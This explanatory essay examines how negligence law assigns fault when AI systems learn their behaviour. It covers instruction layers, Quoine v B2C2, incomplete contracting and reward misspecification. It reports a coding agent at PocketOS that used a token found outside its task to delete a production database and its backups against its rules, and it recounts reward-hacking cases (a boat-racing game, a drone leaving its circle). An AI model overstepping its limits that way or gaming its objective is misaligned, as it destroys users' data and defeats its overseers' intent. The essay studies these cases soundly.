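# Why the goals of AI systems are hard to specify in law, and how this complicates assigning fault

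## Negligence, and how a learning system gets its behaviour

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which people must pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, describes it as the most developed and most widely available claim for personal injury in US law, which makes it an obvious starting point for anyone injured by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The court looks at what someone did or failed to do, and usually at what that person could have foreseen. With older software, both questions lead back to rules that a programmer wrote. Most current AI systems instead get their behaviour from training, and people then direct them with short instructions that leave much unsaid. This makes it hard to state what such a system's goals were and to show who was careless in setting them.

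### The five elements

State courts built up negligence law case by case, and its wording still differs from state to state. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that legal scholars divide a negligence claim into four or five elements. The Arizona Supreme Court, for instance, requires a single causal connection between breach and injury, while other courts separate two kinds of cause. Either way, the person who sues (the plaintiff) must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a driver glances at her phone, runs a red light and hits a cyclist.

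The cyclist must first show that the driver owed him a duty, meaning an obligation to take care. Modern courts tend to define this duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and a driver plainly owes it to other people on the road. But some courts hold that a stranger who watches the crash from the pavement has no duty to come to the rescue.

Breach means taking less care than the duty demands. The usual test is what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant met it. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints a provision from the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law US judges often follow. The provision lists three main considerations: how likely harm was, how severe it might have been, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. For example, looking up from a phone takes a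 driver almost no effort, while a collision at a junction can be fatal.

To establish factual cause, the plaintiff must usually show that he would have escaped the injury if the defendant had acted as a reasonable person would, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*. Suppose a driver glances at her phone and hits a cyclist. The glance is a factual cause if she would have stopped in time when watching the road. If her brakes had failed without warning at that moment, the car would have hit him anyway, and the glance would not be a factual cause.

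The requirement of proximate cause excludes liability for consequences too remote from the careless act. The harm must be of a general type that a reasonable person would have foreseen, though courts disagree about how specifically it must be foreseeable. A broken leg is a foreseeable result of running a red light. If the crash also scratched a parked car, and its owner had a heart attack on seeing the damage, the driver would probably not have to pay for the heart attack. VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* gives a similar example, in which a mishap with a paint bucket causes the owner of the car below to have a heart attack.

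The last requirement is injury. The cyclist's broken leg counts, as do the resulting medical bills and lost wages. If the crossing had been empty, the driver might have received a traffic ticket, but nobody could have won a negligence claim against her. Courts also tend to dismiss claims for financial losses without physical harm, which matters for AI systems that trade, book or buy on someone's behalf.

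Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated a harm of that kind, can come up at three of these points: duty, breach and proximate cause. Bad intent comes up at none of them. A pedestrian whom a car knocks down "does not hurt less because the driver intended no wrong", as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning puts it. Fault in negligence is a shortfall from reasonable care, and a court can find it without knowing what the defendant wanted. (Under strict liability, by contrast, a plaintiff need not prove carelessness at all.)

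The driver also can't defend herself by saying that she was doing her best. Courts hold a teenager who has just passed her test to the same standard as a professional racing driver. Choi applies the same principle to AI. A hobbyist who builds models would have to know whatever a reasonably prudent model builder knows, and ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse. But a reasonable builder would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use yet.

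### Who can be at fault

A court can find fault only in a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) notes that AI systems are not legal persons under current US law. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes that exclude them. Tennessee's excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, programs and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's summary, *HB 849*. A Missouri bill would also declare AI systems incapable of bearing fault or liability, as Didonna (2026) reported in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*. The four statutes change little for now, and their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person later.

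Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, says that an AI system is legally a tool, like any other computer system. Some scholars would give such systems a limited legal personality, so that an injured person could claim against the system itself. In practice, Herbosch points out, somebody would have to define what the system can legally do, give it property of its own, and find humans to represent it. The AI Frontiers commentators worry that when a highly autonomous system does harm, an injured person may be unable to prove that any particular human or company was careless. That worry is fair, but making the system a defendant would not remove it, because a judgment against the system is worth only as much as the money that some human or company has put behind it.

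Delaware officials are working on a halfway arrangement, a new type of company that an AI system could manage. The state's Secretary of State and a co-author argued in Fortune (2026) that such a legal identity would create a defined target for responsibility and damages. The legal person would still be the company, not the software. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would require the company's sole member to be an existing business entity, which would have to show that the company had adequate capital and remain open to claims for civil damages. As of mid-November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

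So fault has to rest on someone involved with the system. Abungu imagines a system that controls a home's thermostats, kitchen appliances and electric stove. While the resident sleeps, it switches on the stove and a flammable object nearby catches fire, leaving the resident with burns and smoke inhalation. Such a system might involve three parties: a developer who built the underlying model, a deployer who turned it into a home-control service, and a user who gave it a task for the night. According to Herbosch, software developers typically owe two duties, to make the product reliable and to give adequate instructions for using it. A deployer's duty depends on its relationship to the injured person, as a doctor's does with a patient. Employers also share liability for their employees' carelessness at work, so the defendant will often be a company.

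### Written rules and trained models

In a traditional program, the programmer specifies the response to each input. Herbosch compares this to a vending machine, which releases a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A junk-mail filter written this way might contain the rule "if the message mentions a lottery and the sender is not in the address book, move it to the junk folder". If the filter hides an important email from a real lottery company, an engineer can find the line of code that caused the error and often the name of whoever wrote it.

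A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback. To build a junk-mail filter this way, engineers collect many messages that people have marked as junk or genuine. The filter contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which at first produce answers little better than guesses. A training program feeds in a message, compares the filter's answer with the human label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the filter sorts new messages well, using a rule that is contained in the weights and that no person wrote.

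People do write the objective, the measure that training pushes the system to score well on. A filter's objective must specify how much each kind of mistake counts. Suppose that, on the same batch of mail, one version of the filter hides 2 genuine messages and lets 30 junk messages through, while another hides 10 and lets 5 through. If every mistake counts as one point, the totals are 32 and 15, and training favours the second version. If hiding a genuine message counts as ten points, the totals become 50 and 105, and training favours the first. Herbosch observes that the choice of measure directs the training and that no single measure suits every use. The engineer who chooses between one point and ten makes a decision with real consequences for users without deciding how the filter treats any particular message.

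Large language models, which run chatbots and most current AI agents, go through a longer version of the same process. They are first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In later stages, they produce answers or attempt tasks, and people, other models or automatic checks score the results. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning and the scoring rule the reward function. A score contains very little information about why it was given. If raters prefer an answer that politely declines a dangerous request, the model's weights shift towards similar answers, but nobody has supplied a rule about which requests are dangerous.

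### Prompts, tools and permissions

After training, people direct a model mainly through its prompt, the text it receives when in use. The deployer usually writes standing instructions ("You manage the heating and appliances in this house") and the user adds a request ("Keep the place warm tonight"). A prompt works differently from a line of code because what the model does with it depends on the model's training, so two models can respond to the same sentence in different ways.

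A model that only produces text needs tools to do something like switch on a stove. Tools are functions that other software carries out when the model calls them, such as searching the web, running a program or sending a payment. The software returns the result to the model, the model produces a next step, and the cycle repeats. An AI agent is a system that works this way over many steps with little supervision. Abungu borrows a scale from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that starts at level 0, where humans direct every step. Systems at level 1 select among preset paths, and systems at level 2 select among tools. At level 3, humans set the overall objective and the agent works out how and when to act. At level 4, the agent also writes and runs its own code without human prompting. Agents already do ordinary commercial work. Quinn describes one called Luna, which has handled stock, prices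 and hiring at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, since April 2026.

Permissions are the access an agent has, regardless of its prompt: its passwords, connected devices and spending limits. In Abungu's house, the agent could light the stove whatever the resident asked for that night, because someone had connected the stove to it. If the deployer had added "never use the stove" to the prompt but left the connection in place, safety would have depended on how reliably training had taught the model to follow such instructions. Cutting the connection would have removed the risk but made the product less useful.

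### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the code

The source code of a trained model mostly describes the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights encode statistical patterns, which may not match any concept a person would use. Herbosch gives the example of an image-recognition system that fails when someone alters a few pixels, a change invisible to the human eye. No programmer wrote a line of code that produces this mistake, so a reviewer could not have found it by reading the code.

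Researchers have worked out the computations in some small neural networks and made some progress with larger ones, as Abungu reports. Other methods explain an output after the fact, for instance by finding what change to the input would have changed the output, but these explanations do not always capture how the system reached its answer. Developers could also choose simpler models that a person can follow, but Abungu complains that they routinely put performance first.

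Developers learn what a model does largely by running it on many inputs and observing the outputs. The makers of a junk-mail filter, for example, know that it will sometimes hide a genuine message, even if they cannot say which one. But a correct output does not prove that the system reached it for a sound reason. Herbosch recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up on the questioner's body language. A model that passed its tests by relying on a similar incidental cue may fail when the conditions change.

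A court that asks what a machine was told to do assumes that the machine follows written rules, so that reading its instructions reveals its behaviour. The Delaware General Assembly bill stays close to that assumption when it defines AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". By contrast, another Missouri bill, the Missouri Senate's *SB 1474*, defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviour that no human specifically programmed. Both descriptions fit the agent in Abungu's house. A court that investigated the fire could find an objective that engineers chose for training, a prompt that the deployer and the resident wrote, and a connection that somebody set up, but it might not find an instruction to turn on the stove in any of them.

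## What it means to say that a machine was instructed

An instruction is a direction that a developer, deployer or user gives a system about what to do or avoid. People who say that a machine did what it was told usually mean a single instruction, such as the sentence a user typed. But several people had shaped what the agent in Abungu's house would do before it lit the stove, at different times and in different ways, and probably none of them had seen everything the others wrote.

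### The layers of instruction

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) argues that people wrongly use the single word "instruction" for three separate layers, those of the developer, the deployer and the user. The developer layer needs to be split further, because developers influence a model in two different ways.

The training objective is an instruction only in a loose sense, because the model never receives it as text. Suppose the reward function for a coding model gives one point whenever the model's program passes a set of tests. The developer has told the training software what to count. Training then produces a model that tends to write passing programs and may also have other habits that happened to score well.

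The other is the developer's written policy, for example that the model should ask before doing anything irreversible. Developers can train a model on examples that fit the policy, or add the policy to the text the model receives with each task. Either way, the policy is a direction in words that somebody chose, though usually a very general one.

The deployer's system prompt (the standing instructions described in the previous section) adapts the model to a particular business. The user's request is usually the most specific instruction, but it also leaves the most unsaid.

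In Brinsa's example, a user wants an agent to draft a reply to a customer complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then emails private information to the wrong person, no single prompt explains the result.

Permissions are separate from all these directions. If a company tells an agent to spend no more than $500 but gives it a card with a $10,000 limit, the agent can spend $10,000, because other software enforces the card limit but not the $500 rule. If a user asks an agent to book a flight and nobody has connected it to a payment system, it can't buy the ticket. People can also describe the permissions wrongly. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a set of security tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models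 in the prompt that they had no internet access, when the test machines were online.

"Someone instructed the machine to do it" can mean at least three things. Someone may have directed the act itself ("switch on the stove"). Someone may have set a goal ("keep the place warm"), and the system chose the act as a means to it. Or the act may simply have resulted from how people built, prompted and connected the system. The last meaning covers everything software does, so it can't help a court tell careful conduct from careless.

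### AI systems as tools

On the simplest legal view, an AI system is a tool, and whoever directs it answers for what it does. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, defended this view at a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026. When someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he argued, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson saw humanlike descriptions of AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. Ferguson also made a factual claim, which Brinsa relays. When AI companies had said that a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what people had told it to do. (An audit trail is a log of what a system received and what it did.)

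This view has several advantages. A court doesn't need a theory of what happens inside a neural network, because it can rely on ordinary evidence about who wrote the prompt, who issued the password and which commands the agent ran. A company that sells or uses an agent because it works without supervision also shouldn't escape liability by pointing out that nobody was supervising it, and this view rules out that excuse. Finally, since only legal persons can be at fault, a court that blamed the software would have nobody to hold liable.

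Ferguson's remarks may matter in practice. Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will now need to log who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Days after the event, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). But Brinsa, who broadly welcomes the remarks, points out that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports them.

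The factual claim also depends on what "told" means. Suppose the log from Abungu's house contains the request "Keep the place warm tonight", followed by the agent's command to the stove. Based on the same log, Ferguson could correctly say that the agent was carrying out its task, and the resident could correctly say that nobody told it to use the stove.

### A trading program that followed its rules

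In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its software had made contracts without a human watching. The case concerned contract, not negligence, but it shows in detail how judges can trace a machine's act back to a person.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the offers that kept the market going. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but, through an oversight, did not update that program, which could then no longer fetch prices from other exchanges. The list of open orders shrank. Quoine's platform calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.

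The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoin at the market price, for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had designed almost all of its software, set the price of 10 bitcoin. The program calculated its prices from the orders already on the exchange, so it would have stopped if there were none. Boonen therefore wrote in a fallback price, which he called a "deep price".

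Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A more flexible rule can apply if the other side only ought to have known but also behaved unconscionably. So the case depended partly on what B2C2 knew, but nobody at B2C2 had seen the trades before they went through.

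Four of the five judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he wrote the deep price that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They would also have considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Otherwise a programmer could discover a counterparty's mistake, leave the software running and claim ignorance. The evidence was that Boonen had thought such trades unlikely and had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2. To know of the customers' mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". B2C2 won the contract claim but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

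The method worked because the program was deterministic, which the court defined as always producing the same output from the same input. It could not develop its own responses. Lawyers could trace the strange price to the line of code that produced it and ask the programmer why he had written that line. The trial judge, whose reasoning the appeal judgment quotes, compared this to learning why a kitchen blender was run by asking the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on.

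Even here, establishing that both companies' programs ran exactly as written did not show who had been careless. The careless party was Quoine, mostly because it failed to make needed changes after the password update and lacked safeguards.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's approach artificial. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen had in fact emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Mance's view, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and people who trade through them have not agreed to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

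### When no programmer chose the rule

The trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own". The Singapore Court of Appeal also tied its test to deterministic programs. The law journal article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems that can give different outputs for the same input and that run without human involvement.

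The word "deterministic" is slightly misleading here. Engineers can often set a language model to give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. That would satisfy the first half of the court's description, but it wouldn't help anyone identify the answer's author. Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had chosen the rule. The program's consistency mattered because it let the court connect that choice to the trades.

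Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a system on years of market data, with profit as the objective, and the system had come to offer ether at 10 bitcoin whenever the order list emptied. The engineers could explain why they rewarded profit, but nobody could explain why the price was 10 rather than 2 or 50, because nobody had picked it. A court could still ask whether the engineers had tested the system on an empty market and why they had not capped its prices. The answers would help the court judge how careful the engineers had been, but would not show that anyone had instructed the system to sell at 10 bitcoin.

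Mance's test would be less affected by the change, since it doesn't depend on what a programmer had in mind. But a court can use it only to decide whether to undo a trade, not to identify anyone who failed to take care. Many harms that lead to negligence claims, like the burns in Abungu's house, also cannot be undone.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and management software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 it was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it had a problem with a password or similar credential. It responded by trying to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

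To delete the volume, it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. Railway's system accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation. The volume held both the live customer database and its backups, so both were lost in about nine seconds.

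The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that could not see their bookings. PocketOS reverted to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. The missing data was later restored, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

The table takes Crane's account as accurate and asks, layer by layer, whether anyone had instructed the agent to delete the volume.

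| Layer | Who set it | What it contained | Instructed to delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Anthropic | A measure of success across many tasks | Not this volume; any influence on the act is unknown |
| Cursor's standing rules | Cursor | No destructive git commands unless the user asks | No, and arguably forbidden |
| Project rules | PocketOS | Safety rules for this codebase | No, and forbidden in Crane's view |
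| Request | PocketOS | A routine task in staging | No, though fixing the credential problem may have been part of the task |
| Permission | Railway designed the token, PocketOS stored it | Power to delete volumes | Not a direction, but the agent had the access |

Brinsa accepts that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. An investigator who looked only at the rules would probably conclude that the agent disobeyed, but Railway's records would show a valid token and a properly formed request.

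Even the first finding is less certain than it looks. The rule the agent quoted afterwards banned "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as a forced push. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command. A sensible engineer would read the rule as a warning against destroying things in general, as Crane did. But a lawyer for Cursor could argue that the rule did not cover the deletion, and a lawyer for a rental firm could reply that it should have.

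People also disagree about the permission. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production code (the live system). Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Both accounts can be true. Someone at PocketOS left a working token where the agent could read it, and apparently nobody there ever decided that the agent should be able to delete the database. Permission can mean either actual access or approval of a particular use, and it is possible to have the first without the second, as when a cleaner's key happens to open the safe but nobody has said the cleaner may take the money.

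Crane gives a lot of weight to the agent's written "confession". Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked an accusing question tends to produce text that fits the question, whether or not the text matches the process that led to the deletion. The command log is much better evidence, so Ferguson is right to prefer audit trails. In this case, though, the trail would show that a token created by a person was used to send a deletion command nobody had asked for.

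Crane's practical lesson, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", seems right. He wants limits built into tokens and deletion commands, so that safety does not depend on how a model responds to a prompt. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* likewise reports that he emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model.

### Autonomy as something people set up

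Ferguson's defenders have a good reply in Brinsa's description of autonomy as "an engineered condition". Someone chose the model, wrote its standing instructions, connected it to tools, issued its passwords and decided which actions needed approval. An agent can act without being asked only because people set it up that way. On this argument, it hardly matters whether anyone instructed the PocketOS agent to delete the volume, because people gave it all the power it used.

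The reply does establish that a company can't avoid responsibility by describing its software as an independent actor, because people set the conditions under which the software acted. In any incident like this one, a court can examine the decisions of the people and companies involved, and in that sense someone is answerable.

It doesn't show who was careless, or about what. On Crane's account, PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. Railway let a single request delete a volume, gave its tokens far more power than their users needed, and stored backups beside the original data. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying a live system. Anthropic had trained a model that, by its own later description, guessed when it should have checked. All four companies helped set up the agent's autonomy.

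The test for factual cause does little to narrow this down. The database would have survived if the token had covered only web addresses, if Railway had required a confirmation that the agent couldn't give, or if PocketOS had kept the token elsewhere. A plaintiff could therefore argue that several companies caused the loss, but would still have to prove a breach by at least one of them. Setting up an autonomous system can't be a breach on its own, because everyone who uses an AI agent does that, and treating it as a breach would amount to strict liability.

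Ferguson himself has asked for more than that. In September 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. He argued, in Brinsa's summary, that a company may sell a product with both legal and illegal uses unless it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer intends an illegal one. In December 2025, under Ferguson as chair, the agency cancelled its order against Rytr. By similar reasoning, showing that Railway issued the token or that Anthropic trained the model would not be enough, and a court would want to know what each company had reason to expect.

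In *Quoine*, the judges could put that question to one man about one number. At PocketOS, the relevant decisions included how to design the token, whether to store it, how to word the rules and where to keep the backups. People at different companies made these decisions, probably without this deletion in mind. There is some evidence of what they should have expected. Crane says that Railway's users had been asking for more limited tokens for years. If that is true, it would be harder for Railway to argue that nobody had seen the danger.

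## Why goals and expectations cannot be written out in full

Cursor's rule against destructive git commands did not cover storage volumes. A longer list could have included them, but it would still have left something out. The specification of an AI system is everything that people have written down about what it should do, from its training objective to its prompts and limits. An expectation is something that other people may fairly count on the system to do or avoid, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The car rental firms that used PocketOS had probably never asked for an AI agent to leave their bookings alone, but they could fairly count on it to do so. The study of contracts helps to explain why specifications cover less than people expect.

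### An objective as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system's objective with hiring a person. The ideal is what economists call a complete contingent contract. It would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, and a court or another authority would enforce it. Under such a contract, the worker would always do best for herself by doing what the employer wanted.

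In practice, people can't write contracts that cover every case, even when the terms look complete. Suppose a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the text covers neither case.

People sign incomplete contracts anyway because they can rely on more than the text. Judges fill gaps, industries have customs, and most people have a good idea of what others would condemn. Both sides know this when they sign, so neither has to fear that the other will exploit every omission.

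A reward function does the same job as the payment terms in a contract. A reward function should score every action correctly in every situation, but designers tend to get it right only for the situations they thought about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling the same targets, and it never finished the race.

Training software applies a reward function as written, and no judge or custom adds the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that AI systems will need some way to draw on norms from outside their objectives.

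The main example is a robot that carries boxes across a room. It trains in an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When someone puts it to work, a vase of water stands in its usual path. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot earns one point per box and can move 60 boxes an hour in a straight line but only 55 if it goes round the vase. The detour lowers its score by five points an hour and breaking the vase doesn't lower it at all, so the robot scores best by knocking the vase over.

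Suppose an employer hires a person on the same terms, paying a fixed sum per box and not mentioning vases. She walks around the vase. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, her contract contains an implied term against breaking the vase, which she can work out for herself.

An engineer could add a penalty for broken vases, but whether breaking one is wrong depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will slow their recovery, they will care very much. A broader penalty for changing anything in the room would also penalize moving the boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a machine is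 impossible, just as writing a complete contract is. The machine would have to predict, as the human worker does, how the people around it would judge the act.

### How courts supply missing terms

Judges have had to explain how they find contract terms that nobody wrote. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) traces one English approach to *The Moorcock*, an 1889 case about a ship's berth. The court inferred a promise to take reasonable care that the berth was safe, because the deal would have been unworkable without it. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), an English court imagined a bystander suggesting a term during the negotiations. The term is part of the contract if the parties would have replied with an irritated "Oh, of course!"

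US courts reason similarly. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Wood had the exclusive right to market a fashion designer's wares in return for a share of the profits, but he had not expressly promised to market them. Judge Benjamin Cardozo inferred a promise to make reasonable efforts, partly from the exclusive right and the profit share.

Under the bystander test, the worker is clearly expected to avoid breaking the vase, because she and her employer would both have said "of course" if someone had asked. The robot's developer would say the same, but nobody asks during training, so the developer's answer has no effect on the robot's weights.

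The law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, has a related idea called implied authority. An employee who buys stock for a shop has implied authority to take steps that nobody listed, such as choosing a supplier, but not to mortgage the building. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares implied authority with the position of an AI system that has to work from an imperfect objective.

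*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison with contracts to large language models. It gives the example of a model trained to be helpful, which may learn to write long answers because these score well, even when the extra length helps nobody. The paper also presents an opposing view, that comparing the problem to a contract makes it look like a simple agreement and hides the political question of who decides what a model should do.

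This criticism matters for negligence, because the injured person is often a stranger. A cyclist has no agreement with the driver who hits him, or with the company that wrote the driver's software. A court can't fill the gaps in a deal that never existed, so it asks what a reasonable person would have done. (Some product liability rules instead refer directly to the safety that people are entitled to expect.)

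### Why people leave gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons why contracts are incomplete and match most of them to reasons why AI objectives are incomplete. The table uses their list and adds some examples.

| Why a contract has gaps | Why an objective has gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every case | Designers overlook side effects | The training room had no vase in it |
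| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering work costs money | A developer decides not to model rare accidents |
| A court could not verify the term | Engineers cannot turn the behaviour into a workable score | Courtesy towards other drivers |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the objective | A company corrects a model after users complain |
| The parties expect a judge to settle disputes | Developers leave hard cases to someone else | A robot stops and asks a person about the vase |

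Parties to a contract also leave terms vague because they disagree. As Arbel and Hoffman explain, a phrase like "reasonable efforts" can let two companies sign a deal without settling an argument. This reason applies less well to AI systems, since engineers don't bargain with the machine. But people inside a company can disagree too, and a policy that tells a model to be both helpful and harmless lets them put off deciding what it should do when the two conflict.

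Rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who considered paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on test preparation and less on everything else, including creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A fixed salary might work better. Similarly, engineers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for arriving quickly may then make the car less considerate. So adding another precise target doesn't necessarily make a system safer, and a court shouldn't assume that a longer specification is a more careful one.

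The reason for a gap in an objective also matters when a court assigns fault. If a developer knew about fragile objects and left them out to save a week's work, a jury can weigh that week against the likely damage. If the developer never thought of them, the jury has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have. Both sides can use the claim that gaps are routine and predictable. A defendant can argue that a gap does not prove fault, because every objective has some. A plaintiff can reply that anyone who knows this should test for gaps and limit the damage they can cause.

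### The drone that left its circle

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, retell a story from a 2014 conference at Stanford. Engineers were training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards the centre. It improved for a while, but then began to turn away from the centre whenever it came near the edge, and flew out of the circle. After a long search, the engineers realised that each time the drone left, they had switched it off and someone had carried it back inside. The drone had learned to leave the circle as a quick way back to the middle. The story is second-hand, but the mechanism is familiar. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective in a way the designers did not want.

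The article gives no figures, but illustrative ones show how this could happen. Suppose the circle has a radius of 10 metres and the drone flies at 1 metre a second. Each second, it receives one penalty point for every metre between it and the centre, and training favours the lowest total. A drone that starts 9 metres out and flies straight in receives 9 points, then 8, and so on down to 1, a total of 45. If it flies outwards instead, it receives 9 points and then at most 10 as it crosses the edge. The engineers then switch it off and carry it to the centre, so its total is at most 19.

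The same sums explain why the drone went wrong only near the edge. From 7 metres out, it loses 28 points by flying in and 34 by leaving, so it does better to fly in. From 8 metres, it loses 36 by flying in and 27 by leaving, so it does better to leave. An engineer who tested the drone only in the middle of the circle would have seen nothing unusual.

With these numbers, a penalty of 50 points for crossing the edge would remove the shortcut. But the engineers would first have to know about the shortcut, and they could not have found it by reading the objective. Distance from the centre was a sensible measure of what they wanted. The loophole came from their habit of carrying the drone back, which they had not thought of as part of its training. A court reading the objective line by line would probably have found no mistake in it.

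The extra penalty would also create a new problem. If someone walked into the circle and the drone could avoid them only by leaving, it would lose 50 points for leaving and none for hitting the person.

### Rules, standards and orders to a machine

Legislators and judges face the same difficulty when they write down what a machine must do. Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people must do ("drive no faster than 55 miles an hour"), from standards, which leave the details for later ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Lemley and Casey consider what would happen if a court ordered a robot to behave. The order would in effect bind a company, which would have to change the robot.

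Lemley and Casey point out that people's imperfect obedience to orders is useful. If a judge forbids a landowner to cut timber and a rotten tree is about to fall on the neighbour's house, the landowner will cut it down and no court will punish him. Software that contained the same order would follow it every time, and would leave the tree standing.

Suppose a statute or court order names an outcome, such as that a company's self-driving cars must not hit pedestrians. Taken literally, this treats hitting a pedestrian as infinitely bad and gives no weight to any other harm. To remove a tiny risk of hitting someone, a car might run into other vehicles, or avoid ordinary streets altogether and add to the traffic on crowded motorways. Naming an outcome also leaves the means open, as it did with the drone. For example, an algorithm that must minimise reoffending may do so through racial profiling.

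A list of prohibitions restricts the means, but each prohibition needs exceptions. Drivers understand that they may cross a double yellow line to avoid running over a child, and no sensible police officer would ticket them for it. If a car follows the rule as code, someone has to write that exception. The drafter should then add exceptions for adults, and perhaps for dogs and deer. Squirrels are a harder case, because swerving into oncoming traffic to save one could kill somebody. Deciding such cases means weighing harms against each other, which requires a number for each harm, so the order is no longer a list of forbidden acts.

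Prohibitions can also fail to achieve their purpose. If a court forbids a parole algorithm from considering race, the algorithm may learn to use a substitute, such as the street where a prisoner grew up, which in a segregated city gives much the same information. A ban on considering sex can even harm the people it is meant to protect. Men reoffend more often than women, so an algorithm that ignores sex will overestimate the risk that women pose.

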